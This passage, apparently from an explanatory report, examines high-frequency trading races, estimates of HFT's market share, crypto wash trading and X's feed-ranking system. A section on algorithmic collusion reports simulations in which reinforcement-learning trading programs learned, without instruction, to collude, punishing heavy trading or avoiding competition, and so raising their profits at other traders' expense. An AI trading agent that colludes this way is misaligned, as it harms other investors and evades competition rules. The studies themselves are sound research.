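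Now suppose being fast costs each firm $150 an hour. The five firms just break even, and a sixth would cut each firm's share to $125 and lose money. Together the five spend $750 an hour on speed, exactly what investors pay in spreads, so investors pay for the whole race without taking part in it. If being fast cost only $75 an hour, ten firms would compete and still spend $750 in total. The Richmond Fed writes in a summary of the model that competition uses up the firms' net profits but does not remove the arbitrage opportunities, so firms always have a reason to invest in more speed.

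Budish and colleagues found this pattern in the prices of an S&P 500 future in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical time available to profit from a gap between the two prices fell from 97 to 7 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), while the profit per opportunity hardly changed. They valued this one type of trade at about $75 million a year.

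### Counting the races in London

Ordinary market data don't show how much racing there is in total, because they record only messages that change the order book. In the example above, they would show one purchase at $100.02, but not Firm B, Firm C or the late cancellation. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) instead uses the full exchange of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the replies that told losers they were too late. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator where two of the three researchers worked, used its legal powers to obtain the messages. The 2021 working-paper version describes about 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies, sent on 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

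Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same offers, at least one tried to trade, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The allowed gap averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

A share in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, averaged 537 races a day, about one a minute. If the relevant messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have fallen within 500 microseconds of each other. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange second but was processed first because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. The day's races in an average FTSE 100 share lasted 0.043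 seconds in total but accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume.

Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of both race wins and race losses. Four of them were mainly snipers, which took 57 percent of the volume traded in races and supplied 11 percent. The other two took 22 percent and supplied 31 percent. Slower participants supplied the remaining 58 percent, so races mostly moved money from them to the fastest firms. Speed did not fully protect the top six, which also lost money on the quotes that others took from them in races.

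The average race was worth just under £2, and 29 percent of races showed a loss when Aquilina and colleagues valued them ten seconds later. But with about 71,000 races a day, profits came to £132,000 a day on this one exchange. That was 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races. At the second rate, races cost someone who buys $10,000 of shares about 53 cents and a fund that trades $1 billion about $53,000. Aquilina and colleagues think households need not worry about this cost when planning their savings, though it matters to large investors.

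Investors paid an average of just over 3 basis points to trade immediately, measured from the midpoint between the bid and ask prices. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut this cost by 17 percent. They didn't observe a market without it, and they assume that competition would force market makers to pass on the whole saving. The result also depends heavily on how far apart two messages can be and still count as a race. The saving would be 7 percent with a limit of 50 microseconds and 42 percent with a limit of 3 milliseconds. A longer limit includes slower firms that were racing, but also some that were responding to later news.

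Aquilina and colleagues estimated total race profits from trading volume, which explained 81 percent of the daily variation in those profits, and volatility, which explained a little more. For a whole year of trading, they estimated profits of about £60 million in the United Kingdom and about $5 billion across the world's stock markets. Other definitions of a race gave global estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made trading unusually heavy and volatile, the central estimate was $7 billion.

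The global figure assumes that a given amount of trading and volatility produces as much race profit elsewhere as it did in London during nine weeks of 2015. Other markets may produce more or less. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so there are more places for a quote to go stale. An exchange with few fast firms, however, may have few races. The estimate also excludes futures, government bonds, currencies and options.

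Even if $5 billion is the right figure for the prize, the waste is probably smaller. The model of Budish and colleagues implies that firms spend the whole prize on speed, because new ones keep entering until nobody makes a profit. If only six equal firms compete, the formula for the bicycle licence suggests they would spend five-sixths of it, or about $4.2 billion. Part of that goes to exchanges, which charge for fast data and for space next to their computers. Any amount they charge above the cost of the service is also a transfer. The waste is the engineers' work and the towers, cables and chips that could have been put to other uses.

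### What investors gained from automation

Computers have also made trading cheaper. This is hard to prove by comparing shares, because algorithms may prefer shares that are already cheap to trade. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity*, avoided this problem by studying a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Until 2003, dealers called specialists published the best quotes by hand. The exchange then automated the job over several months, switching some shares before others. After each share switched, algorithms received quicker feedback and sent more messages in it, so the researchers could separate the effect of the algorithms from other differences between shares.

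Spreads on large companies' shares narrowed after the switch, and market makers lost less to better-informed traders. A larger share of news reached prices through revised quotes rather than trades at old ones. This is strong evidence in favor of algorithmic trading as it existed in 2003, but algorithmic trading includes the programs that pension funds use to split up large orders. The evidence doesn't show that investors benefit when a firm cuts its reaction time from ten microseconds to five. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms still measured their speed in milliseconds then, which suggests that investors gained more from the arrival of computers than from the later race to make them faster.

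In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan used Nasdaq data to study whether HFT makes prices more accurate. They split each price movement into a permanent part, which reflects news, and a temporary part, which is an error that soon disappears. HFT firms traded in the direction of the permanent changes and against the errors, even on the most volatile days. They did this with orders that accepted other traders' quotes. When they posted their own quotes, they tended to lose to traders who knew more.

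By this measure sniping improves prices, since Firm A's purchase in the example removes an out-of-date offer, but the market maker's cancellation would have removed it 12 microseconds later. Brogaard and colleagues found that HFT firms' trades predicted prices only seconds ahead, and a manufacturer deciding whether to build a factory gains nothing from a share price that is right a few seconds sooner. Most of this information is foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense. Correcting temporary pricing errors is more useful, because it protects investors who happen to sell while the price is too low.

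### Faster prices and less research

Accurate prices also depend on research, which fast traders can make less profitable. Suppose an analyst spends $50,000 to discover that a retailer's sales have collapsed, and her fund starts to sell its shares. Fast traders' algorithms detect the pattern in the first few orders and lower their bids before the fund has finished selling. The discovery earns her less than she expected, so she may not do similar research next time.

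Brian Weller tested for this effect in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018), using almost 55,000 quarterly observations of American shares. He measured how much of a share's price movement in the month up to and including an earnings announcement came at the announcement itself. If a price falls by 10 percent over that month, and 8 points of the fall come at the announcement, investors had worked out little beforehand. More of the movement came at the announcement for shares with more algorithmic trading. A rise of one standard deviation in algorithmic trading reduced the information in prices before the announcement by 9 to 13 percent.

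Some of this lost research may also have been mere foreknowledge. Society loses more when the research would have led the retailer's lenders or suppliers to change their plans before the retailer published its sales, or when the retailer would never have published them.

Weller's result and the evidence for narrower spreads may have the same cause, though they seem to conflict. In Baldauf and Mollner's model in *High-Frequency Trading And Market Performance* (2015), faster trading discourages research, so market makers trade with fewer customers who know more than they do. The market makers then lose less and can quote narrower spreads, but prices become less informative. A narrow spread can therefore be partly the result of less research. Baldauf and Mollner also find that an ordinary order book generally doesn't achieve the best available balance between narrow spreads and informative prices.

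The other findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Hendershott and colleagues compared automated quotes with quotes that specialists updated by hand, while Aquilina and colleagues compared an automated market with the same market without sniping. For example, automation could have cut an investor's cost from 8 basis points to 3, even if eliminating sniping would cut it further to 2.5. Similarly, Brogaard and colleagues studied how quickly prices reflect information that traders already have, while Weller studied how much information traders gather.

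### Batch auctions and speed bumps

If exchange rules cause the race, changing them should end it. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fills them all at a single price. In the race between Firms A, B and C, the market maker's cancellation would almost always arrive before the auction. If it didn't, the three firms would have to bid against one another for the 1,000 shares, and the price would rise to about what the shares were worth. Firm A's 12-microsecond lead over the cancellation would matter only if the auction took place within those 12 microseconds, which would happen in about one race in 8,000.

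Batch auctions would not eliminate the spread, because market makers would still lose to people with private information. If the earlier example had 25 jumps an hour that only one trader knows about, in addition to its 25 public jumps, the condition would become 75*h* = 50(4 − *h*), and the half-spread would rise from 1 cent to 1.6 cents. Batch auctions would remove the losses from public jumps and bring the half-spread back to 1 cent.

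The practical evidence on batch auctions is thin. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds until March 2020, when it moved to continuous trading. The pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere that month, so before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret. Some European venues run auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second alongside ordinary order books. Volume in these auctions grew sharply in 2018, but this followed new European rules that capped trading on venues that hide their quotes, so the growth is weak evidence that investors were trying to escape snipers.

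Bad weather provides a cleaner test of the diagnosis, though not of the cure. Rain weakens microwave signals, so a storm between Chicago and New York can erase the fastest firms' lead while slower fibre links keep working. In *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (2020), Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found that market makers lost less to adverse selection during such disruptions and that trading costs fell. These findings fit the model of Budish and colleagues and are hard to reconcile with the view that investors need the fastest links.

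A speed bump is a deliberate delay to incoming orders. The American exchange IEX sends orders through a 38-mile coil of fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. This doesn't help a market maker cancel a quote before a sniper takes it, because the cancellation is delayed as long as the sniper's order. The delay mainly protects orders whose prices are updated by IEX's own computer, because those updates aren't delayed. Other exchanges have proposed delaying only orders that would take a quote, which would give the market maker time to cancel it.

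Toronto's Alpha exchange introduced a delay of this second kind in 2015. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that market makers on Alpha benefited but costs rose in the rest of the Canadian market. When a fund buys on several exchanges at once, market makers on Alpha can see the purchases elsewhere and withdraw their offers before the delayed part of the order arrives. Researchers at the Bank of Canada and the country's investment regulator studied the same change and found no effect on costs across the market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected a similar plan from the EDGA exchange because EDGA had not shown that the delay would treat traders fairly.

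The weather study and the London data are good evidence that differences in speed raise investors' costs. There is much less evidence that any particular delay lowers them. The Canadian case also shows that a rule meant to stop sniping can let market makers withdraw offers that an investor relied on.

### Algorithms that learn to collude

Investors benefit from market making only if market makers compete. In the 1990s, human dealers on Nasdaq kept spreads wide by avoiding certain prices, and economists discovered the pattern from the quotes alone. Trading programs that learn for themselves might also keep spreads wide, without any human deciding that they should.

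Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji examined this possibility in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a 2025 working paper. They simulated a market in which a few speculators know more than everyone else about what an asset is worth. If the speculators buy heavily, the price rises towards that value and their profits shrink, so they earn most as a group by trading cautiously. But each one could earn more by trading heavily while the others hold back. Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with reinforcement-learning programs, which try out actions and repeat those that earn more. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, yet they earned more than they would have by competing with each other.

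The programs reached this result in two ways. In some markets, they learned to punish heavy trading. When the price suggested that one program had traded heavily, the others did the same for a time, which made cheating unprofitable. This works only if programs can distinguish heavy trading from random price movements. In noisier markets, they colluded through a mistake in learning. A program that tried heavy trading and happened to lose money stopped trying it, so it never learned that heavy trading was usually profitable. Because all the programs made the same mistake, none competed hard.

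Collusion of this kind leaves prices less informative and raises the speculators' profits at other traders' expense. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo found a similar problem in market making. They simulated learning programs that set quotes for better-informed customers, and the programs charged more than the competitive price. The excess shrank as more programs joined the market.

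Both studies are simulations, and neither is evidence that real trading firms' programs collude. Such programs may need a very long time in a stable market to learn to cooperate, but trading firms constantly rewrite their software. Collusion by these programs would still pose a legal problem, because competition law mainly forbids agreements and the programs never make one. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a related concern, that trading programs might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely.

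### Which parts serve investors

Market making is human-aligned by the working definitions. Investors pay the spread and get an immediate trade, and automation has made that service cheaper. In London, market makers earned only about 0.2 basis points outside races after their losses to better-informed traders, so there is little sign that they overcharged. This would change if their programs learned to keep spreads wide.

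Latency arbitrage is human-detached because the winner's profit is another trader's loss, which investors cover through wider spreads. It could have been classified differently if it made trading cheaper for everyone else, but evidence from the storms suggests that the fastest links make trading more expensive.

The same equipment often serves both market making and sniping, since a market maker needs speed to cancel outdated quotes before snipers trade against them. An accountant therefore could not divide a firm's spending on microwave towers into useful and wasteful parts. Much of the defensive spending is wasteful too, because the market maker needs it only while snipers are equally fast.

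Trading on what other investors' orders reveal is harder to classify. It can narrow spreads for investors who have no special information, but it takes some of the profit from those who do research. Whether it is harmful depends on how useful the research it discourages would have been, which Weller's data can't show.

Manipulation is human-antagonistic. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large orders it intends to cancel, so that others misread demand and trade at bad prices. Manipulation can be hard to tell apart from legitimate trading. In July 2025 India's securities regulator accused Jane Street, an American trading firm, of pushing up a bank-share index with morning purchases while holding much larger options positions that would profit when the index fell back. Jane Street denied manipulation and described its trades as ordinary arbitrage between the options and the shares.

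## How much algorithmic trading has grown

HFT firms' share of American stock trading rose quickly between about 2005 and 2009, then slipped to roughly half of all trading and seems to have stayed there for the rest of the 2010s. The amount they trade and the revenue of the largest firms have kept growing, but much of that growth comes from busier markets, higher prices and other lines of business. In some newer markets, a large part of the reported trading was fake.

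### Six things to count

Suppose a firm sends 50 orders, each to buy 100 shares, then cancels 49 of them and buys 100 shares at $20.00 with the last. A second later it sells them at $20.01 with a single order. The firm spends 90 cents on wages, data and equipment for this trading.

| Measure | In the example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 51 | The load on exchanges' computers | How much changes hands, since firms cancel most orders |
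| Trades | 2 | How often firms deal | Growth in business, if firms split the same purchase into smaller pieces |
| Value traded | $4,001 | The firm's place in the market | What the firm earns, or whether prices alone have risen |
| Revenue | $1 | What the firm takes from trading with others | Whether it came from market making or from sniping |
| Profit | 10 cents | What the owners keep | The cost of a speed race, which can eat up the profit |
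| People and capital | The staff and machines | What other industries could have used | How much goes on speed, since firms rarely publish a breakdown |

The last row matters most for judging the size of the human-detached part of trading, because the waste in a speed race consists of engineers and equipment. It also has the least data, since most published figures count orders, trades or volume.

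The number of trades is especially misleading over long periods. *Written Testimony to the United States Senate* (Tabb, 2012) reports that the average American share trade shrank from about 1,500 shares in 1997 to about 300 in 2012, so buying the same number of shares took about five times as many trades. Larry Tabb, who ran the consultancy TABB Group, also told the senators that virtually all US share trading was already automated, including 100-share orders entered on a broker's website. Algorithmic trading in the broad sense therefore had little room left to grow in American shares, and the disputed claims about growth concern HFT.

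### Where the famous percentages came from

*High-frequency trading under scrutiny* (Mackenzie, 2009) reported in the Financial Times in July 2009 that HFT made up as much as 73 percent of daily US share volume, up from 30 percent in 2005. Both figures came from TABB Group. In September, TABB lowered its estimate to 70 percent in a press release available from Mondo Visione as *New TABB Group Research On US Equity High-Frequency Trading Examines Strategies, Sizing* (2009). TABB acknowledged there that unclear definitions and a lack of evidence left the exact share open to debate. A month later, TABB's research director, Adam Sussman, gave a figure of 61 percent. TABB explained that HFT made up 70 percent of "trading volume" but 61 percent of "share volume", according to the blog post *What Percentage of U.S. Equity Trades Are High Frequency Trades?* (2010).

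Sussman said that to arrive at the number, TABB took data from 115 head traders at institutional investors and extrapolated to the rest, used other records to estimate what small investors traded, and checked its method with several HFT firms. He admitted that the industry would never reveal its true number. The result depended heavily on guesses about how much everybody else was trading.

Other consultancies' estimates for the same year differed. Aite Group's *New World Order* (2009) put HFT at more than 60 percent of volume in February. Celent put it at 42 percent in the last quarter, based on assumptions about how many hedge funds and trading firms had adopted strategies that depend on speed. The starting point is also uncertain. CNBC reported in 2010 that TABB's estimate was now 56 percent and that HFT had been practically nothing five years earlier, although TABB's own figure for 2005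 was 30 percent.

Later estimates were lower. Malakian's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* cites TABB's figure of 51 percent, down from 61 percent in 2009, and mentions a newspaper that still printed 70 percent the next day. Aite's estimate fell from 60–65 percent in 2009 to 48–50 percent, according to Markets Media's *Spotlight on HFT Dims*. Both consultancies reported a fall, and each presumably made the same kind of errors from year to year, so the account of a fast rise followed by a levelling off is probably right. The height of the peak is very uncertain, because estimates for 2009 alone run from 42 to 73 percent, a gap about three times as wide as the fall that TABB later reported.

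American officials have not settled on a figure for high-frequency trading's share of the market, and no American regulator publishes a regular series. The *Equity Market Structure Literature Review* (2014), by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), notes that estimates circulating in 2010 typically exceeded 50 percent. Part of the difficulty is that the term has no precise legal or regulatory definition in the United States, as the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) explains. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), which Congress ordered, describes algorithms as a pervasive part of the market.

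HFT firms can also trade much more even when their share of the market stays flat. American stock trading averaged 10.9 billion shares a day in 2020, 55 percent more than in 2019, according to *Market Structure Recap 2020* (2021), a review by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. If HFT firms did half of the trading in both years, their volume also rose by 55 percent. The pandemic explains much of that jump, but volume did not fall back for good, and in 2025 it averaged roughly 17 billion shares a day. Some of the later increase came from very cheap stocks, because this measure counts a 50-cent share the same as a $200 share.

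### Two counts of one European market

*High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014), a study by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), used order message data, which the consultancies did not have. National regulators collected every order and trade in 100 shares from nine countries during May 2013. The data covered 12 trading venues and included 456 million messages and 10.5 million trades, or about 43 messages for each trade.

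Bouveret and colleagues then counted HFT in two ways. First, they used company websites, press articles and, in some cases, advice from supervisors to identify firms whose main business was HFT. They found 20 such groups among 394 and counted all of those groups' activity as HFT. Second, they measured how fast each firm acted, regardless of how it described itself. If the quickest tenth of a firm's order cancellations and changes in a given share took less than 100 milliseconds, they counted all of the firm's trading in that share as HFT.

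| Share of the market, in percent | By type of firm | By speed of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24 | 43 |
| Number of trades | 30 | 49 |
| Number of orders | 58 | 76 |

HFT made up 24 or 76 percent of this market, depending on the measure, for the same shares in the same month. Most of the difference between the columns comes from investment banks, which did 61 percent of all trading by value. About a third of that trading counted as HFT when classified by speed, and none when classified by type of firm. No HFT firm was a direct member of the Spanish exchange, so HFT's share of value there was zero by type of firm and 32 percent by speed.

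Bouveret and colleagues treat 24 percent as a lower bound, because the list of firms leaves out the banks' fast trading desks. They treat 43 percent as a likely upper bound, because the speed test can overcount. If a bank runs one fast desk and also buys shares slowly for pension funds, all of its trading in a share can be counted as HFT. The speed test's result also depends on the cut-off, with HFT making up 37 percent of value traded at 50 milliseconds and 60 percent at 500 milliseconds.

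This last result matters for measuring trends, because computers get faster every year and more firms pass a fixed test of 100 milliseconds even if they trade the same way. A series built on that test would show HFT growing when ordinary brokers had merely bought new servers. Bouveret and colleagues suggest a relative test, such as whether a firm is faster than the median on its exchange. That removes the drift, but a relative test can't show the whole market speeding up.

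### Automated futures trading and AI

The record is better for American futures, because exchanges there make traders mark each order as manual or automated. Richard Haynes and John Roberts, economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, used these marks to compare the two years to October 2014 with the following two, and found that automated trading had increased. The increase attracted most attention in farm products such as dairy, grain and livestock, where farmers and ranchers complained that automation was making the markets less useful to them (Markets Media, 2017). Haynes and Roberts found in an update, CFTC (2018), that automated trading had kept rising in every major product group.

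A separate CFTC report covered 30 futures contracts between January 2013 and December 2018. The automated share of orders rose in all the markets, and automated orders were smaller than manual ones and stayed in the order book for less time, according to a summary in the National Law Review. By the end of that period, at least 70 percent of trading was automated in seven of eight markets, all but livestock, according to Gizmodo.

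This is good evidence that automation kept spreading after HFT's share of the stock market had stopped rising, but it doesn't measure HFT. A grain merchant who hedges her harvest through a broker's program counts as automated, just as an HFT firm does. The growth in farm futures may have come from either, and the marks alone don't distinguish between them.

Figures on AI in trading measure activity even less directly. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that the share of algorithmic-trading patent applications with AI content had risen from 19 percent in 2017 to more than half in every year since 2020. Patents show what firms hope to use, and applicants have had growing reasons to label their work "AI". In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 percent of British financial firms said they used AI, including for tasks such as spotting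 fraud and answering customers. Only 2 percent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

### What the trading firms earn

HFT's revenue collapsed while its share of volume was slipping. 24/7 Wall St.'s *High-Frequency Trading Profits Crushed … but Danger Remains Unchecked* (2013) cites TABB's estimates that revenue from US shares fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.8 billion in 2012. Business Insider's *The fastest traders on Wall Street are in trouble* gives TABB's estimate of $1.1 billion for 2016 and its forecast of less than $1 billion for 2017. Prices had become unusually calm after the financial crisis, and firms that profit from price movements earn less when prices move less.

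These estimates are weaker than they look. In 2009 TABB assumed a profit of 0.24 cents per share and multiplied it by the number of shares it believed HFT firms traded, so any error in the volume estimate carried over to the dollar total. It is also unclear whether the series measures revenue or profit. The press called it revenue, but *Market Data Revenue Analysis* (Tabb, 2018) labels what appears to be the same series "profitability". The low figures are also hard to reconcile with the estimate by Aquilina and colleagues that latency arbitrage alone is worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. American shares make up a large part of world trading, so either TABB's total was too low or the London results behind that estimate overstate the value of latency arbitrage elsewhere.

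The race continued even as revenue fell. Tabb's slides show the big exchange groups' quarterly income from market data and connections rising from about $265 million in 2010 to $428 million in 2018, and trading firms pay part of that. *How high-frequency trading hit a speed bump* (Meyer, Bullock and Rennison, January 2018) describes how several leading firms had joined together to build one fast link between Chicago and Tokyo, instead of a link each. The former head of another HFT firm recalled that when such a route was proposed a few years earlier, his first choice was for nobody to build it, because once it existed everyone would have to pay for it. This is very close to the working definition of a human-detached contest.

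Since then the largest firms have taken in far more than any figure in TABB's series. Jane Street had net trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025, a record, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). That was almost double its $20.5 billion in 2024, when Citadel Securities, a market maker that fills many orders from small American investors, took in $9.7 billion. Hudson River Trading, which became known for high-speed trading, had trading revenue of $11.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to 东方财富网's news item *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026).

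Anyone who put these numbers after TABB's would conclude that HFT had grown about forty-fold since 2017, and this would be badly wrong. TABB was estimating what all HFT firms earned from US shares. Jane Street's figure covers one firm's trading in shares, bonds, options, commodities and currencies around the world, at any speed. Its results for the first quarter of 2026 show how much the speed can vary. The firm took in $16.1 billion, and Finance News Network's *Jane Street Records Staggering Q1 Trading Haul* attributes the strength of the quarter to volatile markets, to positions held for anything from several minutes to days, and to the rising value of stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic. (The article prints these sums as Australian dollars, apparently by mistake, since its figure for 2025 is the same 39.6 billion that VCCircle gives in US dollars.)

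A gain on a stake in Anthropic does not depend on trading speed. Positions held for days may depend on research into what assets are worth, and market making in bonds is a service to anyone who wants to sell one. None of the firms publishes a separate figure for high-speed trading, so its growth since 2017 is unknown. The published revenue does support the more modest claim that firms which began with fast trading have become very large and that much of their recent growth came from other activities.

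### Trades with oneself

All the figures so far are based on the assumption that the trades were real. In a wash trade, the same person is on both sides. Someone who passes a coin back and forth between two of his own accounts 1,000 times at $100 creates $100,000 of volume and still owns the coin. It costs him only the exchange's fees, and an exchange that fakes its own volume doesn't pay any. American law forbids wash trading in shares and futures, but many cryptocurrency exchanges have operated beyond the reach of such rules. Exchanges have a strong motive to fake volume, because websites rank them by it and customers prefer busy exchanges.

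Lin William Cong and colleagues estimated the scale of wash trading in *Crypto Wash Trading* (2023), using trades from 29 exchanges in 2019. They looked for patterns in real trading that fake trades tend to lack. In many kinds of real data, the leading digit is a 1 about 30 percent of the time and a 9 less than 5 percent, and traders tend to choose round amounts, such as half a bitcoin. Regulated exchanges showed these patterns, but many unregulated ones did not.

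To estimate the amount of wash trading, Cong and colleagues compared unregulated exchanges with regulated ones. Suppose regulated exchanges have three trades of uneven size for every round one. An unregulated exchange that reports 100 round trades and 900 uneven ones then has 600 more uneven trades than expected, so 60 percent of its volume is suspect. By similar reasoning, they estimated that wash trades made up more than 70 percent of reported volume on the average unregulated exchange. The estimate would be too high if those exchanges had more customers who trade by program, since legitimate algorithms also trade in uneven amounts. But the same exchanges failed several tests that do not depend on round numbers, so legitimate algorithmic trading is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

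Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, have a similar problem. Polymarket, one of the largest, records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can see which accounts trade with each other. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2025), Allen Sirolly and colleagues at Columbia University searched these records for groups of accounts that traded mostly among themselves, and classed about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years as probable wash trading. The share reached nearly 60 percent in one week of December 2024, fell below 5 percent by the following May and was back at about 20 percent in October 2025. Polymarket charged no fees on most trades, and many users hoped it would eventually give its own token to active traders, which would have given them a reason to fake activity.

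Programs also profit from arbitrage on these markets. If a "yes" contract costs 48 cents and a "no" contract costs 49, a program that buys both pays 97 cents and is certain to receive a dollar. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) puts the profits from such mismatches on Polymarket at about $40 million in the year to April 2025. This is a better guide to the value of arbitrage there than any volume figure, because trading with oneself raises volume without producing a trading profit.

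### From a threefold rise to 20 percent

Suppose high-frequency trading (HFT) firms traded $100 billion on a crypto exchange in one year and $300 billion three years later. It would be fair to say that HFT had tripled, but three corrections make the increase smaller.

| Step | Later year | Growth since the first year |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | $300 billion | 200% |
| Remove $60 billion of wash trades | $240 billion | 140% |
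| Remove $60 billion from banks that the exchange has only now begun to class as HFT firms | $180 billion | 80% |
| Undo a 50 percent rise in coin prices (180 ÷ 1.5) | $120 billion | 20% |

HFT firms were dealing in only a fifth more coins than before. But the corrections must apply to both years. If $20 billion of the first year's trading was also fake, the real starting point was $80 billion, and growth was 50 percent instead of 20. Analysts will understate growth if they correct only the recent data, and will usually overstate it if they correct nothing.

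Adjusting for the price rise shows whether firms are trading more coins. The unadjusted figures are better for measuring how much money the firms are competing for, because a snipe that gains a hundredth of a percent earns more dollars when each coin costs more.

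## How recommender systems turn attention into revenue

Most social media platforms are free to use and make their money from advertisers. They can sell more ad views when people stay longer and come back more often, so they put great effort into recommender systems, which choose what each person sees next. It is harder to tell what users get from these systems than what customers get from a market maker, because users spend time rather than money, and that time has no market price.

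### From millions of posts to one feed

X, formerly Twitter, released the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In notes to the May release, X (2026) describes how the system builds a feed.

Suppose a nurse opens the app. The system looks up which accounts she follows and what she has recently liked, shared and replied to. It then collects candidate posts from a store of recent posts by accounts she follows and from a search of everyone else's posts. For the search, one neural network turns her history into a list of numbers and another turns each post into a list. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to score the post. If the entries stood for gardening and football, the nurse's list might be (0.9, 0.1), a post about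 roses might be (0.8, 0) and a match report (0.1, 0.9). The post about roses would score 0.72 and the match report 0.18. Real lists are much longer, with 256 entries in the small model that X released, and their entries don't have such clear meanings.

The system discards duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen and anything from accounts she has blocked. A further network, adapted from the language model Grok-1, then estimates how likely she is to take each of 15 actions on each remaining post. Eleven of them are signs of interest, such as liking the post, replying, lingering over it or following its author. The other four are choosing "not interested" and blocking, muting or reporting. A post's score is the weighted sum of the 15 probabilities:

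score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + … + *w*₁₅ × P(report)

X's notes don't give the weights, so the weights and probabilities in this example are invented, and it uses only four of the actions.

| Action | Weight | A friend's holiday photos | A stranger's political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 6% |
| Linger | 2 | 20% | 40% |
| "Not interested" | −20 | 0.1% | 1% |
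| Score | | 0.68 | 1.25 |

The photos score 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.20 − 20 × 0.001 = 0.68. The insult ranks first, although the nurse is four times as likely to like the photos. If the weight on "not interested" were −100, the photos would rank first, with 0.60 to the insult's 0.45.

X says it has removed all hand-engineered features and lets the network learn from behaviour. But even perfect predictions of replies would not determine how much a reply should count in the ranking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* reports that platforms change their weights often and that Twitter's 2023 formula put a high weight on predicted negative feedback. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the newer release is unlikely to settle the long-running arguments about whom X favours, partly because it covers only some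 of the code.

After scoring, the system lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the nurse doesn't follow, and sorts the list. A last filter removes spam and violent posts. A separate module then inserts advertisements and limits which ones appear near sensitive posts. Suppose an advertisement follows every fifth post and advertisers pay $5 per thousand views. If the nurse reads 50 posts, she sees 10 advertisements and the platform earns 5 cents. If a better ranking keeps her reading for 60 posts, the platform earns 6 cents.

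Her responses help determine her next feed, and platforms train later models on such responses. But they have no responses to posts that the system never showed. Pinterest, a site for collecting and sharing pictures, therefore shows people some new posts whose appeal it can't yet predict. To measure the effect, it withheld new posts from one group of users and removed the same amount of content at random for another. *PinEqualizer* (2026) reports that showing new posts had short-term drawbacks, but that a gain in retention (users continuing to come back) outweighed them.

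### From a wish for connection to revenue

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the goals that companies set at each stage of the chain that Edelman and colleagues sketch, from a wish for connection to quarterly revenue. The paper came out of a workshop with 18 participants, most of whom had worked on ranking at large platforms.

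Suppose a nurse joined a social media platform to stay close to her sister, who has moved abroad. The platform's ranking formula uses predicted actions, such as replies, in place of that goal. To give replies more weight, engineers test the change for a week or two and launch it if clicks and views go up. Over six to twelve months, their team compares users who received all its changes with a holdout group that received none. The company's leaders set targets for daily active users and revenue. All of these numbers could rise even if the nurse spent the whole year arguing with strangers and hardly heard from her sister.

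Measuring results over a longer period catches some mistakes. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking for clicks alone and also began to count watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants generally considered responses that take more effort, such as a long comment or a bookmark, a better sign of lasting interest than a quick like. But there is no agreed method for weighting these signals to keep the most users. Experiments would have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations of weights.

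There is strong evidence that ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent an average of 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram over three months. Revealed preference would suggest that they liked the ranked feed better.

### When more engagement means a better product

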